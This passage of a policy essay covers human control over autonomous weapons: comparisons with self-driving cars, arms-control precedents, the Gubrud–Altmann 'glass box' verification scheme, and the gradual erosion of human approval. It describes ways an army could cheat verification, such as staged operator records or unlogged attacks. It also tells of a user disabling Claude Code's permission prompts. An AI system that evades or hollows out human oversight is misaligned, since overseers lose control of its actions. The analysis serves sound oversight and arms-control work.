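Schneider suggested to Horowitz that an autonomous weapon might compare to a tired soldier as a Waymo does to a human driver. Carmakers compete to remove the driver, and a company that falls behind can lose a great deal of money. But nobody on the road is trying to make the cars fail, and regulators can impose the same rule on every carmaker in a country, while no authority can impose one on rival armies.

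Crash data also makes it possible to decide when a car no longer needs a driver. Researchers can compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, and California could take the cars off its freeways when they failed there. But an army may have only a few days of fighting to judge a new weapon by, and its enemy will change tactics as soon as it finds a weakness. If the army keeps the results secret, outsiders can't tell whether the weapon worked or was worth the risk.

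Courts can make a carmaker pay for injuries its product causes, as happened to Tesla in Miami. In the game above, lawsuits increase *c* because they make other people's injuries a cost to the company. Foreign civilians injured by a drone usually have very little chance of suing the army that launched it, so although the army has a strong reason to avoid hitting its own troops, it has a weaker one to avoid hitting these civilians.

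These differences make the limit on cars easier to remove safely. Most people would welcome an end to the driver requirement once the evidence was good enough, and regulators could restore it if removing it proved to be a mistake. With weapons, competition could lead militaries to drop the requirement for human control before anyone had such evidence.

### Which limits on weapons have held?

Countries have sometimes given up weapons or ways of using them, even without inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) identifies a weapon's military value as the most important factor in whether such limits hold. Limits are also more likely to hold when the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, and each side can tell whether the other is complying.

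The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked very well. Armies can still use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distance, and an army that can shoot enemy soldiers gains little from being able to blind them.

The limits on submarine warfare failed in the Second World War. Under a 1936 agreement, a submarine generally had to bring a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship. But submarines had little room for extra people and were easy to attack once they surfaced. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

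| | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Attacks without human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | High | High under jamming, lower when there is time to decide |
| Is the rule clear? | Yes | Fairly | Yes, if a person must approve each target |
| Cost of obeying it | Very low | The submarine gives up its best protection | The weapon needs a link and an operator |
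| Can others see a violation? | Usually, from the injuries | Usually, from survivors and lost ships | Rarely |

A drone that has to wait for approval is more like the submarine. It must stay in contact with its operator, which exposes it to jamming just as surfacing exposed a submarine to gunfire. This suggests that a ban covering every kind of attack is unlikely to last. A narrower ban, for example on autonomous weapons that target people, would take less away from armies and might be easier to keep.

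A human-in-the-loop limit is more likely to last for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that an American law and a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi both call for keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions. Few countries have these weapons, and their leaders have strong reasons to prevent a launch they didn't order. Engineers also have no data from nuclear wars to train an AI system on. In the game, *c* is enormous and is unlikely to fall below 1 just because AI improves.

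### Could inspectors tell who approved an attack?

Inspectors can't see from outside whether a drone waits for approval. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference could be a single checkbox on a screen, and that no country would let foreigners read its weapons' code. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the software choosing the targets may run on a distant computer that commands many drones, rather than on the drone itself.

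Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking attacks afterwards instead. Their system would work like this:

1. The operator's console records what she saw, which commands she gave and who she was, up to the moment she orders the attack. Her army keeps the record.
2. A device on the console stores a digital fingerprint of the record and the time of the order. They call this device a "glass box" because anyone may examine its design.
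3. The console sends the fingerprint and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the data from both boxes.
5. If they later suspect that nobody approved an attack, they ask for the original record and check that it matches the fingerprint.

Suppose a drone fires at 14:03:20. If the console issued the order at 14:03:18, the record is consistent with human approval. If the console issued it at 14:03:25, the drone fired before it was ordered to. Someone who stole the fingerprint would learn nothing from it about the army's tactics.

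Altmann's 2024 version lets inspectors choose attacks at random as well as investigate suspicious ones, such as those where the reactions were too fast for a person or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. Inspectors would wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months. He thinks the cost would be negligible because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks.

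Random checks could work well against careless violations. If an army logged 1,000 attacks and 50 of them lacked approval, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one violation. But an army that meant to cheat would leave the illegal attacks out of the log or use drones without glass boxes. Inspectors would then need wreckage, witnesses or intelligence to discover these attacks.

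The fingerprint proves that nobody changed the record later, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. An army could have software give the order and add a staged video of an operator. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

Small attack drones are a harder problem because they explode, destroying the data they carry. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but jamming could block the transmission. Inspectors who found a record missing could not tell whether the army had cheated or lost the signal. He acknowledges that his proposal still needs rules for these weapons and a systematic study of cheating.

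Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, inspections and intelligence would together deter countries from cheating on a ban. In 2013 they also expected powerful autonomous weapons to need testing on a scale that would be hard to hide. This is still plausible for fighter jets, but much less so for small drones, whose makers can add a cheap guidance module and improve it with a software update.

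Their system could still help an honest country prove that a person had approved an attack, and it would make cheating riskier. The targeting records in the Senate committee's defence bill, which Liang described, could give the United States part of such a system for its own use. Altmann suggests that countries could also start voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the fingerprints.

He considers political will the main obstacle, and recent events support his view. The Geneva talks have not produced a binding rule that inspectors could enforce. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries endorsed the document from a February 2026 summit on military AI, compared with about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. The United States and China did not endorse it, although it wasn't binding. Countries that declined are unlikely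 to let inspectors put recording devices on their weapons.

### How approval could wear away

A government can remove a limit openly by issuing an order, changing a directive or rewriting a contract, which gives others a chance to object. The Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic drop its restriction on autonomous warfare led to two court cases and drew criticism from groups such as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

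Gradual erosion attracts much less attention. Suppose an army always requires an operator to approve an attack, but over several years it changes what she can approve:

| Year | What the operator approves | Area | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One truck that she can see | The truck's surroundings | 1 minute |
| 2 | Four trucks in a convoy | A stretch of road | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Any military truck in a box on the map | 1 square kilometre | 10 minutes |
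| 4 | Any military vehicle in a larger box | 25 square kilometres | 1 hour |

The year 4 approval covers 25 times the area of the year 3 approval and lasts six times as long, so the drone has 150 times as much opportunity to encounter something its operator didn't expect. The army can still say every year that a person approved the attack.

Pentagon policy would probably catch the change in year 3, because it would make the drone an autonomous weapon. It might not catch the change in year 4 if officials had already approved the weapon for broad use. It also probably wouldn't catch a change in how carefully people approve targets. If a commander gave operators ten seconds for each target instead of a minute, the weapon would be the same, but the operators would probably miss more mistakes.

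Ukrainian drones can already finish an attack without their pilots. Schneider expects the distance they fly on their own to grow from one mile to five, and the number of drones per person from one to fifty. Hepworth and colleagues also expect soldiers to direct more machines at once, and think armies should move from controlling each machine to commanding it. That could be sensible with good machines, but each human decision would cover more of what the machines do.

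Schneider gives an everyday example from using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It kept asking for permission to act, and he kept pressing the key to agree, until he found a setting that turned the requests off. He said this had been "totally fine so far" and much faster. An officer whose software had been right hundreds of times might feel the same about approving targets, especially since people tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

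The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that human oversight could become a fiction that armies maintain because the alternative is uncomfortable. An army could make this easier to notice by recording how many targets and how large an area each approval covers, and how long the operator spends on it. Investigators could then see if the typical approval grew from one target to twenty while the written rule stayed the same.

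*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that human control will become harder to restore as armies buy more autonomous weapons. This is probably right. An army that relied on 20 operators instead of 500 could restore the old approval rule overnight by changing a software setting, but it would need months or years to train another 480 operators.
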